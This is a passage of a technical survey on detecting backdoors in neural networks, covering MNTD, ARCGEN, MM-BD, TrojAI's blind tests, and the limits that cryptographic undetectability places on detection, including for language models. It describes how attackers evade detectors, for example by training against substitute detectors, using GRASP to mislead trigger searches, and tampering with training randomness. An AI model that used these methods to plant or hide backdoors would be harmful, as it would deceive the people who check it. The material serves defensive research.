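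**An architecture discriminator.** A second classifier, $D$, learns to identify a proxy's architecture from its features. If $a_i$ is the true architecture of proxy $i$ and $D_{a_i}(e_i)$ is the probability that $D$ assigns to it, the discriminator minimises

$$L_{\text{arch}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log D_{a_i}(e_i).$$

At the same time, training adjusts the queries and alignment layers to make this loss large:

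$$\min_{X,\,\mathrm{al},\,g}\; L_{\text{det}} - \lambda L_{\text{arch}}.$$

Here $X$ is the query set, $g$ is the backdoor classifier, and Yang and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$. With three architectures, a discriminator that can only guess has a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and a perfect one has a loss of zero. Features that were the same for every model would reduce the discriminator to guessing, but they would be useless for finding backdoors, so $L_{\text{det}}$ penalises them. A gradient reversal layer handles the two opposing aims. It passes the features to $D$ unchanged, then flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the alignment layers.

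**A loss for matching attacks.** The discriminator only makes the groups of features overlap. It doesn't ensure that a particular backdoor looks the same in two architectures. The defender therefore plants every random attack in a proxy of each architecture, and every five passes over the proxies adds a training step that minimises

$$L_{\text{same}} = \sum_{s} \frac{1}{n_s(n_s-1)} \sum_{k \neq l} \big(1 - \cos(e_k, e_l)\big),$$

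where $s$ runs over the attack settings and $k$ and $l$ over the $n_s$ proxies that share a setting. The cosine compares only directions, so the features (1, 2) and (2, 4) count as identical.

During training, ARCGEN randomly masks each proxy's weights, setting some to zero, to imitate variation in architecture. Kolouri and colleagues used dropout in much the same way. The imitation is crude because a ResNet with some weights set to zero still has the layout of a ResNet.

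The finished detector needs no more access than MNTD does, because the new layers only process the target's outputs.

### What the alignment achieves

Yang and colleagues evaluated ARCGEN on 16,896 models. The training architectures were Simple CNN (a small network with a few convolutional layers), SENet18 and ResNet18. The table gives the AUC on the three unseen architectures, first for MNTD and then for ARCGEN.

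| Task and trigger | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, patch | 0.57 / 0.94 | 0.52 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.62 |
| Traffic signs, blend | 0.55 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.48 / 0.57 |
| MNIST, patch | 0.61 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.79 |
| MNIST, blend | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 0.44 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 0.96 | 0.56 / 0.88 |

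ARCGEN scored highest in every cell, though by only a small margin for patch triggers on MNIST with ShuffleNetV2. On ImageNet with patch triggers, it had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88 on the three vision transformers after training only on convolutional networks.

Some of MNTD's poor performance came from mixing architectures, even before it was tested on unseen ones. For patches on CIFAR-10, its AUC on the three seen architectures was only 0.68 to 0.71, while ARCGEN's was 0.92 to 0.94. In Xu and colleagues' study, MNTD had reached an AUC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 patches when every model had the same architecture. The models in the two studies also differ in other ways, but a single set of queries and a small classifier may be too limited to handle several architectures at once.

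To find out which parts of ARCGEN matter, Yang and colleagues removed them from the traffic-sign detector. These AUCs pool all six architectures.

| Version | Patch | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Full ARCGEN | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| Without the loss for matching attacks | 0.860 | 0.887 |
| Without the architecture discriminator | 0.838 | 0.856 |
| Without either | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| Without random masking | 0.842 | 0.883 |
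| Alignment layers moved into the classifier | 0.538 | 0.569 |
| MNTD | 0.746 | 0.757 |

Either alignment loss alone achieves most of the gain, but without either, ARCGEN performs slightly worse than MNTD. Defenders who can't plant every attack in several architectures could therefore omit the matching-attack loss, which would lower performance by about 0.01.

Moving the alignment layers into the classifier left the discriminator to work on the raw outputs, and training failed to converge. The AUC was close to chance even on seen architectures. The discriminator therefore needs the layers, but they are not much use by themselves, since the version with the layers and neither alignment loss did no better than MNTD.

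### Which architectures to train on

The weak results for EfficientNetB0 on traffic signs depend heavily on the training architectures. Yang and colleagues call the weakness an isolated case because ARCGEN did better on EfficientNetB0 with the other datasets. They also repeated the traffic-sign experiment with eight different sets of training architectures, none of which included ShuffleNetV2 or EfficientNetB0. The table gives the AUC for patch triggers.

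| Training architectures | MNTD, ShuffleNetV2 | MNTD, EfficientNetB0 | ARCGEN, ShuffleNetV2 | ARCGEN, EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
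| Simple CNN, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The two sets without MobileNetV2 give the worst results in every column. MobileNetV2 is probably the proxy architecture most similar to the two targets, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, because all three are compact designs whose convolutions process each channel separately.

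Training on more architectures can make a detector worse. Two pairs of rows differ only in whether the training set includes Simple CNN, and adding it lowers seven of the eight AUCs. The largest drop is from 0.90 to 0.73, for ARCGEN on EfficientNetB0. Yang and colleagues also noticed that detectors trained on larger sets of architectures sometimes did worse, and left the reason for future work. Forcing the features of a very simple network to match those of modern ones may discard information that the modern ones share. But leaving out Simple CNN can hurt detection on that kind of network. When trained on the other three architectures, MNTD had an AUC of 0.53 on Simple CNN, and ARCGEN had 0.89.

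This table resolves much of the conflict between the two studies. Replacing Simple CNN with MobileNetV2 in the original traffic-sign experiment raises MNTD's AUC on ShuffleNetV2 from 0.52 to 0.82, which is within the range that Xu and colleagues reported. Their training sets contained only full-sized modern networks, plus MobileNetV2 when it was not the target. But the choice of architectures doesn't explain everything, because MobileNetV2 was one of the easier targets in the dogs-and-cats test even though none of the five training architectures was closely related to it.

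### A detector with nothing to unlearn

A method that trains on no models at all can't be biased towards the architectures it trained on. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, describe such a method. For each class $c$, it searches for the input that makes the model prefer that class by the largest margin:

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} g_k(x)\Big],$$

where $g_c$ is the raw score of class $c$. The search starts from 30 random images and changes their pixels by gradient ascent. It needs no clean data.

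A linear model shows why the target class should stand out. Suppose that training gives every example a margin of at least $\tau$. A clean stop sign $x$ then satisfies $(w_s - w_t)^\top x \ge \tau$, where $s$ is the stop-sign class and $t$ the attacker's target. With an additive trigger $v$, the attacker needs $(w_t - w_s)^\top (x + v) \ge \tau$. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(w_t - w_s)^\top v \ge 2\tau,$$

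so the trigger alone favours the target class over the stop-sign class by twice the margin that training guarantees for ordinary images.

To decide whether the largest $r_c$ is abnormal, the method fits a distribution to the values for the other $K-1$ classes and computes

$$1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1},$$

where $H_0(r)$ is the share of that distribution below $r$. It flags the model if the result is under 0.05. With ten classes, a largest value at the 99th percentile gives 0.087 and passes, while one at the 99.9th percentile gives 0.009 and fails. Yang and colleagues class MM-BD as a black-box method, but the search as Wang and colleagues describe it uses the target's gradients, which a cloud service wouldn't normally provide.

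The next table compares the AUCs of MM-BD and ARCGEN on patch triggers. ARCGEN had trained on the first two architectures.

| Architecture | Traffic signs, MM-BD | Traffic signs, ARCGEN | CIFAR-10, MM-BD | CIFAR-10, ARCGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet18 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
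| EfficientNetB0 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

MM-BD is not trained on any architectures, yet it also did much better on SENet18 and ResNet18 than on the other three. Some of the gap between seen and unseen architectures may therefore reflect how hard backdoors are to detect in each one. The pattern was less clear on MNIST. When Yang and colleagues added MobileNetV2 to the three original training architectures, MNTD's AUC on it rose from 0.57 to 0.87 and ARCGEN's rose from 0.94 to 0.99. Most of MNTD's failure on MobileNetV2 therefore came from the lack of MobileNetV2 examples in its training set. No such test exists for EfficientNetB0 on traffic signs. On ImageNet, where EfficientNetB0 was among the training architectures, ARCGEN's AUC was 0.94 and MM-BD's was 0.75.

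MM-BD was no better than chance on the vision transformers, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Wang and colleagues had used only one architecture per dataset in their main experiments, so they could not have seen this variation. Yu and colleagues later tested MM-BD on 12 architectures. It caught 38.7% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 21.4% of clean ones, even with a threshold tuned for each combination of architecture and dataset. Among CIFAR-10 models with various patches, it caught 28 of 32 EfficientNets but only 2 of 32 GoogLeNets. A detector built without proxies can evidently still depend on architecture, because the assumption that a backdoor produces an outlying margin can hold for one type of network and fail for another.

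### Proxies trained on different data

The defender may also have no data from the target's dataset. Xu and colleagues tested this case by replacing the defender's small sample of that dataset with a different dataset. For MNIST, they used USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, and enlarged its 16-by-16-pixel images to match MNIST's. For CIFAR-10, they picked ten classes by hand from TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet has no airplanes or horses, so they used rockets and camels.

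| Target task | Proxy data | AUC, patch | AUC, blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0.998 | >0.999 |
| MNIST | USPS | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.834 | 0.938 |

The losses are small except for patches on CIFAR-10, but the replacement datasets were also larger, which may have hidden part of the loss caused by the mismatch. USPS has 7,291 training images, compared with the 1,200 MNIST images the defender had before, and the ten TinyImageNet classes have 5,000, compared with 1,000 from CIFAR-10. The replacement classes also still matched the original ones one to one, so a defender would need to know what each of the target's outputs means and find matching pictures.

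Yang and colleagues trained ARCGEN on models that classify ten ImageNet classes and tested it on models that classify ten different ones. Across all eight architectures, its AUC was 0.76 for patch triggers and 0.74 for blended triggers, compared with 0.63 and 0.69 for MNTD. When the training and test classes matched, ARCGEN's AUC for patch triggers was 0.84.

The AUC fell mainly on unseen architectures. For patches, it fell by an average of less than 0.02 on the three seen architectures and by 0.06 to 0.11 on each of the five unseen ones. Unfamiliar data and an unfamiliar architecture seem to lower the AUC more together than either does alone. The overall AUC of 0.76 is also lower than the 0.82 average of the eight separate AUCs. As in the example of architectures A and B, a backdoored model of one architecture can score lower than a clean model of another, so no single threshold works well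 for all of them.

Even when the proxies and the target model are trained on different data, they must have the same number of classes. A detector trained on ten-class models takes ten probabilities per query, so it can't process the output of a 43-class model. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation of ARCGEN and of the earlier query-based detectors.

A defender with no similar data could instead use the bordered pictures of Huang and colleagues, which come from an unrelated dataset. Their full detector still trains its proxies on a small amount of data similar to the target's. They report that a version with one proxy and none of that data had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed backdoors and false alarms) of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 on traffic signs. Flagging every model in a balanced set would score 0.67, so these results are weak, especially for traffic signs.

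### When the architecture is unknown

The defender should first try to identify the model's architecture. If the model was downloaded, the defender can read it from the file and then train matching proxies. At the 15 minutes per proxy that Yang and colleagues report, training another 512 proxies takes 16 hours on eight consumer graphics cards. That is a lot of computing time for one model but reasonable for an architecture that many suppliers use.

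For a model behind a cloud service, Xu and colleagues suggest inferring the architecture from its outputs, as Oh and colleagues did for small digit classifiers. The clusters that cause trouble for MNTD should help here, because they mean the outputs carry information about the architecture. A defender with proxies of several architectures could train a classifier to identify the architecture, then use the detector and threshold for it. The classifier should also have a "none of these" class, since it would otherwise assign every unfamiliar architecture to a familiar one. Nobody has yet tested this combination on backdoored models.

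If the architecture remains unknown, the proxies should cover the designs a supplier would plausibly use for the task, including at least one from each major family. The traffic-sign results are a reason not to add a toy network just because it takes little compute to train. ARCGEN is a better choice than MNTD here, but its detector takes about three and a half hours to train once the proxies exist, compared with half an hour for MNTD.

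As with attack families, the defender can estimate the risk by leaving out one architecture at a time and finding the lowest AUC. The pooled AUC matters too, because the defender won't know which threshold to apply. If the detector's AUC drops to 0.6 on any omitted architecture, a low score for an unidentified model is not a good reason to trust that model.

A defender with white-box access to many models for the same task can also compare them with one another. Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner, their final-layer detector, this way, without a labelled set of reference models to set its threshold. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they added up to three backdoored models to the clean ones and flagged the models whose final-layer statistics were least like the others'. With three per combination, they caught 17 of 18 backdoored traffic-sign models and flagged none of 150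 clean ones. On CIFAR-10, they caught 17 of 18 and flagged none of 126. They don't say whether they also chose the statistics without labelled models. The method requires most of the models to be clean, so it suits a model-sharing site better than a customer who has downloaded only one model.

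## When the attacker knows how the detector works

An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the detector to look for a backdoored model that the detector will classify as clean. The attacks in the last two sections were not designed against the detectors that later examined them. WaNet and BppAttack are meant to be harder to detect in general, but they aren't tailored to a particular detector's queries or features.

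Suppose a detector catches 99 of the 100 backdoored models in a test collection. If the collection is a fair sample of what attackers release, the detector misses about 1% of real backdoors. But an attacker who has a copy of the detector can check a model before releasing it, and needs only one model like the hundredth. The ordinary test measures an average over backdoored models. Against an adaptive attacker, the relevant quantity is the lowest score that any usable backdoored model can get,

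$$\min_{f \in U}\; g(\mathcal{F}(f)),$$

where $U$ is the set of backdoored models that are accurate enough for a buyer to accept and still respond to their trigger.

Researchers can't compute this minimum, so they simulate an attacker and measure how low a score it reaches. If the attack evades the detector, the detector has a weakness. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

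### A random classifier for each check

Xu and colleagues gave their simulated attacker complete knowledge of MNTD, including the tuned queries and the classifier's weights. The attacker evaded the plain version of MNTD every time, and the backdoored models lost a negligible amount of accuracy and attack success rate.

Xu and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to keep the queries and the classifier secret. They also designed MNTD-robust, a three-step version of their detector for an attacker who knows everything except some random numbers that the defender draws shortly before the check.

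1. The defender fills the classifier META with random weights $\theta_0$, drawn from a normal distribution, and never trains them.
2. The defender tunes only the queries, using the proxies that already exist:
$$\min_{X}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta_0),\, b_i\big).$$
3. The defender checks the target as in plain MNTD, but with these queries and the random classifier.

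A classifier with random weights can detect backdoors because tuning adapts the queries to it. Suppose one random classifier gives a higher score when the target assigns a high probability to "2" on the first query. Tuning then adjusts that query to make backdoored proxies assign "2" a higher probability than clean ones do. If another random classifier gives a lower score for a high "2", tuning adjusts the query to have the opposite effect. The two detectors therefore test the target in different ways, even though they use the same proxies.

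Reusing the proxies saves time, because training them takes up nearly all of MNTD's preparation time. If tuning the queries alone takes about as long as training the plain detector, the defender can make a new detector for MNIST in roughly two minutes. The defender can also use one random classifier for a batch of models, as long as the attacker doesn't learn its weights.

In the test of MNTD-robust, the attacker knows the method but not the defender's random numbers. The attacker builds a substitute detector with a different random classifier and makes a backdoored model that evades the substitute. The last column of the table gives the AUC of the defender's own detector on such models.

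| Task and trigger | Plain MNTD, ordinary attack | MNTD-robust, ordinary attack | MNTD-robust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.885 |
| MNIST, blend | >0.999 | 0.995 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.920 | 0.970 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 0.955 | 0.844 | 0.756 |
| Voice commands, patch | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.889 |
| Voice commands, blend | 0.998 | 0.919 | 0.905 |
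| Electricity, patch | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Electricity, blend | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 0.892 | 0.968 | 0.948 |

When nobody is trying to evade the detector, randomness lowers the average AUC only slightly, from 0.971 to 0.962, although the AUC for blends on CIFAR-10 falls by 0.11. The adaptive attack lowers the average to 0.890. That is still much better than a detector that the attacker always evades, but the protection is uneven. Where the AUC is 0.756, the detector ranks a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one in about one pair in four.

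The adaptive attack lowers the AUC of MNTD-robust in all nine rows of the table. The table therefore doesn't support Xu and colleagues' statement that detection sometimes improves under attack, or their inference that evading the wrong classifier can make a model easier to detect. In two rows, CIFAR-10 patches and film reviews, MNTD-robust has a higher AUC under the adaptive attack than plain MNTD has on ordinary attacks, but it was already better than plain MNTD in both rows before the adaptive attack.

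The simulated attacker also trains against only one substitute detector. The random detectors all learn from the same proxies, so they probably share some weaknesses. The fall in AUC suggests that evading one partly helps to evade the others. An attacker who trained against many random detectors would be looking for these shared weaknesses. Xu and colleagues did not test such an attacker, so 0.890 is probably too optimistic for a determined one. They also did not test an attacker who can submit models repeatedly and see the verdicts, though drawing a new classifier for every check should make those verdicts less informative.

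### Two attacks on ARCGEN

Yang and colleagues tried to defeat ARCGEN in two ways. The first targeted its central assumption, that a backdoor has similar effects in different architectures. They simulated an attacker who tried to plant backdoors whose traces depended on the architecture, using five sets of models with three architectures in each. The models classified clean images normally, but the attack success rate stayed near zero. When the attacker didn't try to evade detection, the rate reached 100% early in training. Yang and colleagues conclude that most traces of backdoors don't depend on the architecture. They may be right, but their evidence is limited, because they tried only one method and had designed the detector themselves.

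In the second test, the attacker knew all of ARCGEN's parameters and queries and had a clean model to imitate. The attacker tried to make a backdoored model look clean in its outputs, in the features ARCGEN computes from them, or in the final score. Each version lowered ARCGEN's AUC, but the AUC stayed above MNTD's on every architecture. In a closer look at one traffic-sign classifier, the score fell but did not settle in the range of clean models' scores.

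Yang and colleagues suggest that their queries contain enough trigger-like information to activate any remaining backdoor, so the model would look clean only if the backdoor were removed. They did not test this explanation, and a query can reveal a backdoor without resembling its trigger. Their attack also differs from the one that always defeated plain MNTD, so the result doesn't show that ARCGEN would withstand that attack.

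Detectors that analyze weights face the same problem. Reese and colleagues list evasion among these detectors' main weaknesses, since an attacker can change the weight patterns the detector relies on.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition with a track for outsiders to build backdoors that evade detection. The best entries reduced MNTD to chance, even though the organisers had trained it on models from the same entries. But new detectors then reached an AUC of 1.00 on backdoors made with one of the top three methods.

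### What cryptography rules out

Whoever moves last tends to win these contests. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can end them by catching every backdoor. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They prove separate results for detectors that can only query the model and for detectors that can read all of it.

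| | Black-box result | White-box result, cosine units | White-box result, ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any classifier | one hidden layer with random weights | one hidden layer with random weights |
| Detector's access | queries and answers | all weights and the training data | all weights and the training data |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case | the planted clique problem is hard on average |

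A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. The black-box result uses them to build digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Similarly, only someone with the attacker's key can produce an input that activates the backdoor. Without the key, no practical search would find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

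The theorem covers MNTD, ARCGEN and every other detector that only queries the target. Suppose one of them had an AUC of 0.6 against such backdoors. A tester could train a clean model, score it alongside a model of unknown status, and guess "backdoored" if the unknown model scored higher, tossing a coin for ties. The tester would make this guess for 60% of backdoored models but only 50% of clean ones. This would be an efficient way to tell them apart, which the theorem rules out, so the AUC must be almost exactly 0.5. Better proxies wouldn't help, even if they contained the same kind of backdoor, because each backdoor would have a different key.

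A detector with white-box access, which can read the weights, might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it from someone who inspects the network. But trigger inversion would still fail, because even with the weights, no efficient search can find an input that activates the backdoor.

The white-box results are stronger but cover far fewer models. In the cosine case, the model has the form

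$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where honest training draws the hidden weights $g_i$ at random, leaves them unchanged and learns only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the source of random numbers. No efficient detector can then find the backdoor, even with every weight and the whole training set. The second white-box result is similar but uses ReLU units.

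Training adjusts all the layers of the ResNets and language models in earlier sections, so they are not models of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work that extends white-box undetectability to other neural networks and to language models, in one case under a much stronger cryptographic assumption.

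### Why ordinary attacks remain detectable

The theorems prove that some backdoors escape every efficient detector with the stated access, but not that all backdoors do or that attackers generally use the ones that do. A defender therefore can't certify an arbitrary model as free of backdoors, but a detector can still catch backdoors made by poisoning a dataset and training in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning won't produce backdoors that are undetectable with white-box access, because existing methods can find its traces.

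*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains a limit on poisoning when the rule that separates triggered from untriggered inputs reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches the model this rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training can't install it either.

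Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a large number at a single secret position. After training with 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models separated triggered from untriggered lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, a kind of problem used in cryptography. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists, although the attacker's had memorised many of their training examples.

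This result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone screening a stranger's model does not have. It does show that an attacker who wants cryptographic protection has to use some method other than poisoning labels, such as tampering with the weights or with the randomness of training.

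### What a defender can do

The easiest precaution is for the defender to publish the method but keep the queries, classifier and threshold private, and draw new ones where possible. The results for MNTD-robust suggest that this helps but doesn't give full protection.

The defender can also add evasive models to the proxies, as Reese and colleagues recommend for detectors that read weights. To do this, the defender builds backdoored models designed to evade the current detector, labels the ones that succeed as backdoored, and retrains the detector with them included. The new detector will have its own weaknesses, so the defender has to repeat the process and keep some kinds of evasion out of training to test whether the gains carry over to them.

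Training on evasive examples helps only if the detector's features still contain a trace of the backdoor. The Trojan Detection Challenge gave competitors labelled models with backdoors that the organisers had made hard to detect. On the test models, MNTD had an AUC of only 0.634. The winning team reached 0.9998, using simple statistics of each layer's weights for most of the datasets. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights. But the organisers had not designed these backdoors against the winning detector, so its score doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew how to target it.

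There is good reason to combine detectors that test different properties of a model. A model that gives clean-looking answers to queries may still have unusual weights, and an attacker who has to evade both detectors has fewer usable models to choose from. However, rejecting a model when either detector flags it increases false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of clean models and their errors are independent, this rule rejects 9.75% of clean models.

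Reese and colleagues suggest a different combination for future work, in which a fast weight-based detector screens every model and trigger inversion then examines the suspicious ones. This saves computing time, and a recovered trigger is much better evidence than a score. However, an attacker only has to evade the first detector, because models that pass it never reach the second. Running trigger inversion on a random tenth of the models that pass would give each backdoored model that evades the first detector a one-in-ten chance of being examined.

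A buyer who needs a guarantee needs more than detection. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the supplier prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training algorithm. The buyer must also supply or verify the random numbers used in training, because their white-box attack tampers only with those. Such proofs require much more computation than the training itself. They suit a buyer who is only renting computing power, but don't help one who also relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model, or one who downloads an already trained model.

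## Blind tests, naturally occurring backdoors and false alarms in practice

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers who built a detector also chose the models it was tested on. In a sequestered test, a separate party keeps the models hidden and runs the detector, so the researchers cannot choose the models. The US programme TrojAI, whose final report appeared in January 2026, ran the largest series of such tests.

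### How the TrojAI tests worked

TrojAI ran in rounds, each on one kind of task. For each round, the test team released labelled clean and backdoored models for researchers to train detectors on. In most rounds it kept two more sets hidden, the test and holdout sets. A research team packaged its detector as a single file with all the software it needed. NIST ran the file on a machine with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described this arrangement early in the programme. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, four contractors did most of the work, but outside researchers could also use the datasets and enter the competition.

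Reese and colleagues decided against sending the hidden models to the teams, although this would have been simpler, because people could have examined suspicious models by hand. The scores would then no longer have measured an automatic detector.

| Domain | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Text (sentiment, named entities, question answering) | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Malware and other cybersecurity tasks | 6 | 2,568 |
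| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

These totals include the labelled training models. Two of the datasets, one for images and one for language models, were for testing ways to remove backdoors.

The teams couldn't see the hidden models, but they knew a lot about them. The same people made the labelled and hidden models, usually with related methods, and about half of all the models had backdoors. The labelled models were therefore much better proxies than a defender could make for a stranger's attack. A high leaderboard score is good evidence that a team didn't pick favourable test models, but weaker evidence that its detector would work against real attackers, since researchers made all the attacks.

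### Running detectors on other rounds' models

The test team also checked how specialised the detectors had become by running submissions from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from all three. The rounds were held in August 2020 (round 2), December 2020 (round 3) and February 2021 (round 4). Reese and colleagues describe the results for three teams, identified by their leaderboard names.

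| Team | Submitted to | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | round 2 | good | slight carry-over | poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | round 2 | good | slight carry-over | slight carry-over |
| ARM-UCSD | round 3 | poor | good | poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | round 3 | a little better than ARM-UCSD | a little worse than ARM-UCSD | a little better than ARM-UCSD |
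| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | round 3 | good for several submissions | good | poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | round 4 | poor | poor | good |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | round 4 | good for some submissions | fair for some submissions | good |

Reese and colleagues count it as a success that Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's later detectors worked on more rounds than its earlier ones. But by round 4, the team already had the labelled models from rounds 2 and 3, so its good results on earlier rounds only show that its newer detectors still handled familiar attacks. Running an earlier detector on a later round is much closer to testing it on a new attack, and no detector did well on that test. All three rounds also used the same task and took place in the same programme within about six months.

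The test team compared the detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Some of the detectors that failed may still have ranked the models fairly well but given badly calibrated probabilities. Their failure would then be less fundamental, but a defender would still have had the wrong threshold.

A detector can also overfit, doing well on its own training models and badly on new ones from the same round. To check for this, the test team ran the round 4 submissions on the training models and on the hidden test and holdout models. Three early submissions from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers scored very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to pass the programme's target for the round. TrinitySRITrojAI's last submission also did worse on the training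 models and better on the hidden ones than its earlier work.

Teams could submit repeatedly and see their test scores, so they might have tuned their detectors to the test set without seeing it. That would have made their test scores clearly better than their holdout scores. The test team found no such gap, which makes the leaderboard more trustworthy, at least for this round.

Reese and colleagues report that, across the whole programme, many detectors still worked well when the architecture or source dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to learning rate, number of training passes, model accuracy, trigger characteristics and noise. The finding on architecture seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' results, in which MNTD often failed on unseen architectures, but TrojAI's teams usually had labelled examples of the architectures in the round. The sensitivity to training settings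 is more worrying for a defender, who can read a downloaded model's architecture from its file but may not find a record there of how many passes its maker trained it for.

### Trigger inversion as a rival

Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, uses a model's gradients to search for a small pattern that makes the model give a particular wrong answer, so in its basic form it needs no proxy models. If the pattern works on most inputs, the defender has a candidate trigger to test directly.

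Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. The table gives the best AUC in each of the 17 rounds they list.

| Domain | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.86 |
| Text | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Object detection | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.00, 1.00 |
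| Android malware, network traffic | 0.99, 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1.00 |

Weight analysis matched or beat these figures in several rounds, as the earlier comparison of scores by task showed, but it fell behind in the second object-detection round. The Purdue researchers who won that round point out that the first object-detection round used two model structures and a single dataset, which favoured meta-classifiers, while the second used a variety of both. We would expect this result if a trained detector depends on its proxies resembling the target.

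The competing approaches overlap more than they appear to in the table, because some of the listed methods also learn from labelled models. SRI's image detector, TopoTrigger, reconstructs several candidate triggers, then passes their shape, colour and effect on the labels to a classifier trained on clean and backdoored models. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of training models.

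SRI's method for game-playing agents measures how strongly an agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward respond to small changes in what the agent observes, without reconstructing a trigger. A classifier trained on labelled agents then uses these measurements to decide whether an agent is backdoored. Its AUC was 0.99 in the first reinforcement-learning round and, without any tuning, 0.98 in the next, which had new environments. This is the best example in the programme of a proxy-trained detector carrying over to another round, although both rounds involved agents crossing a grid with lava.

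Trigger inversion takes a lot of computation. Several existing scanners would have needed an average of 50 hours for one object-detection model, when the round allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early. Trigger inversion also assumes that the trigger is consistent and fairly small, and an attacker can interfere with the search. A team that included Indiana University researchers did so with GRASP, a way of training the backdoor so that gradients no longer lead towards the trigger.

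Neither approach transferred easily between domains. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt the same basic idea to a new domain.

### Perfect scores on language models

Four teams had an AUC of 1.00 in the programme's first round on large language models, yet Reese and colleagues describe these models as an unsolved security challenge.

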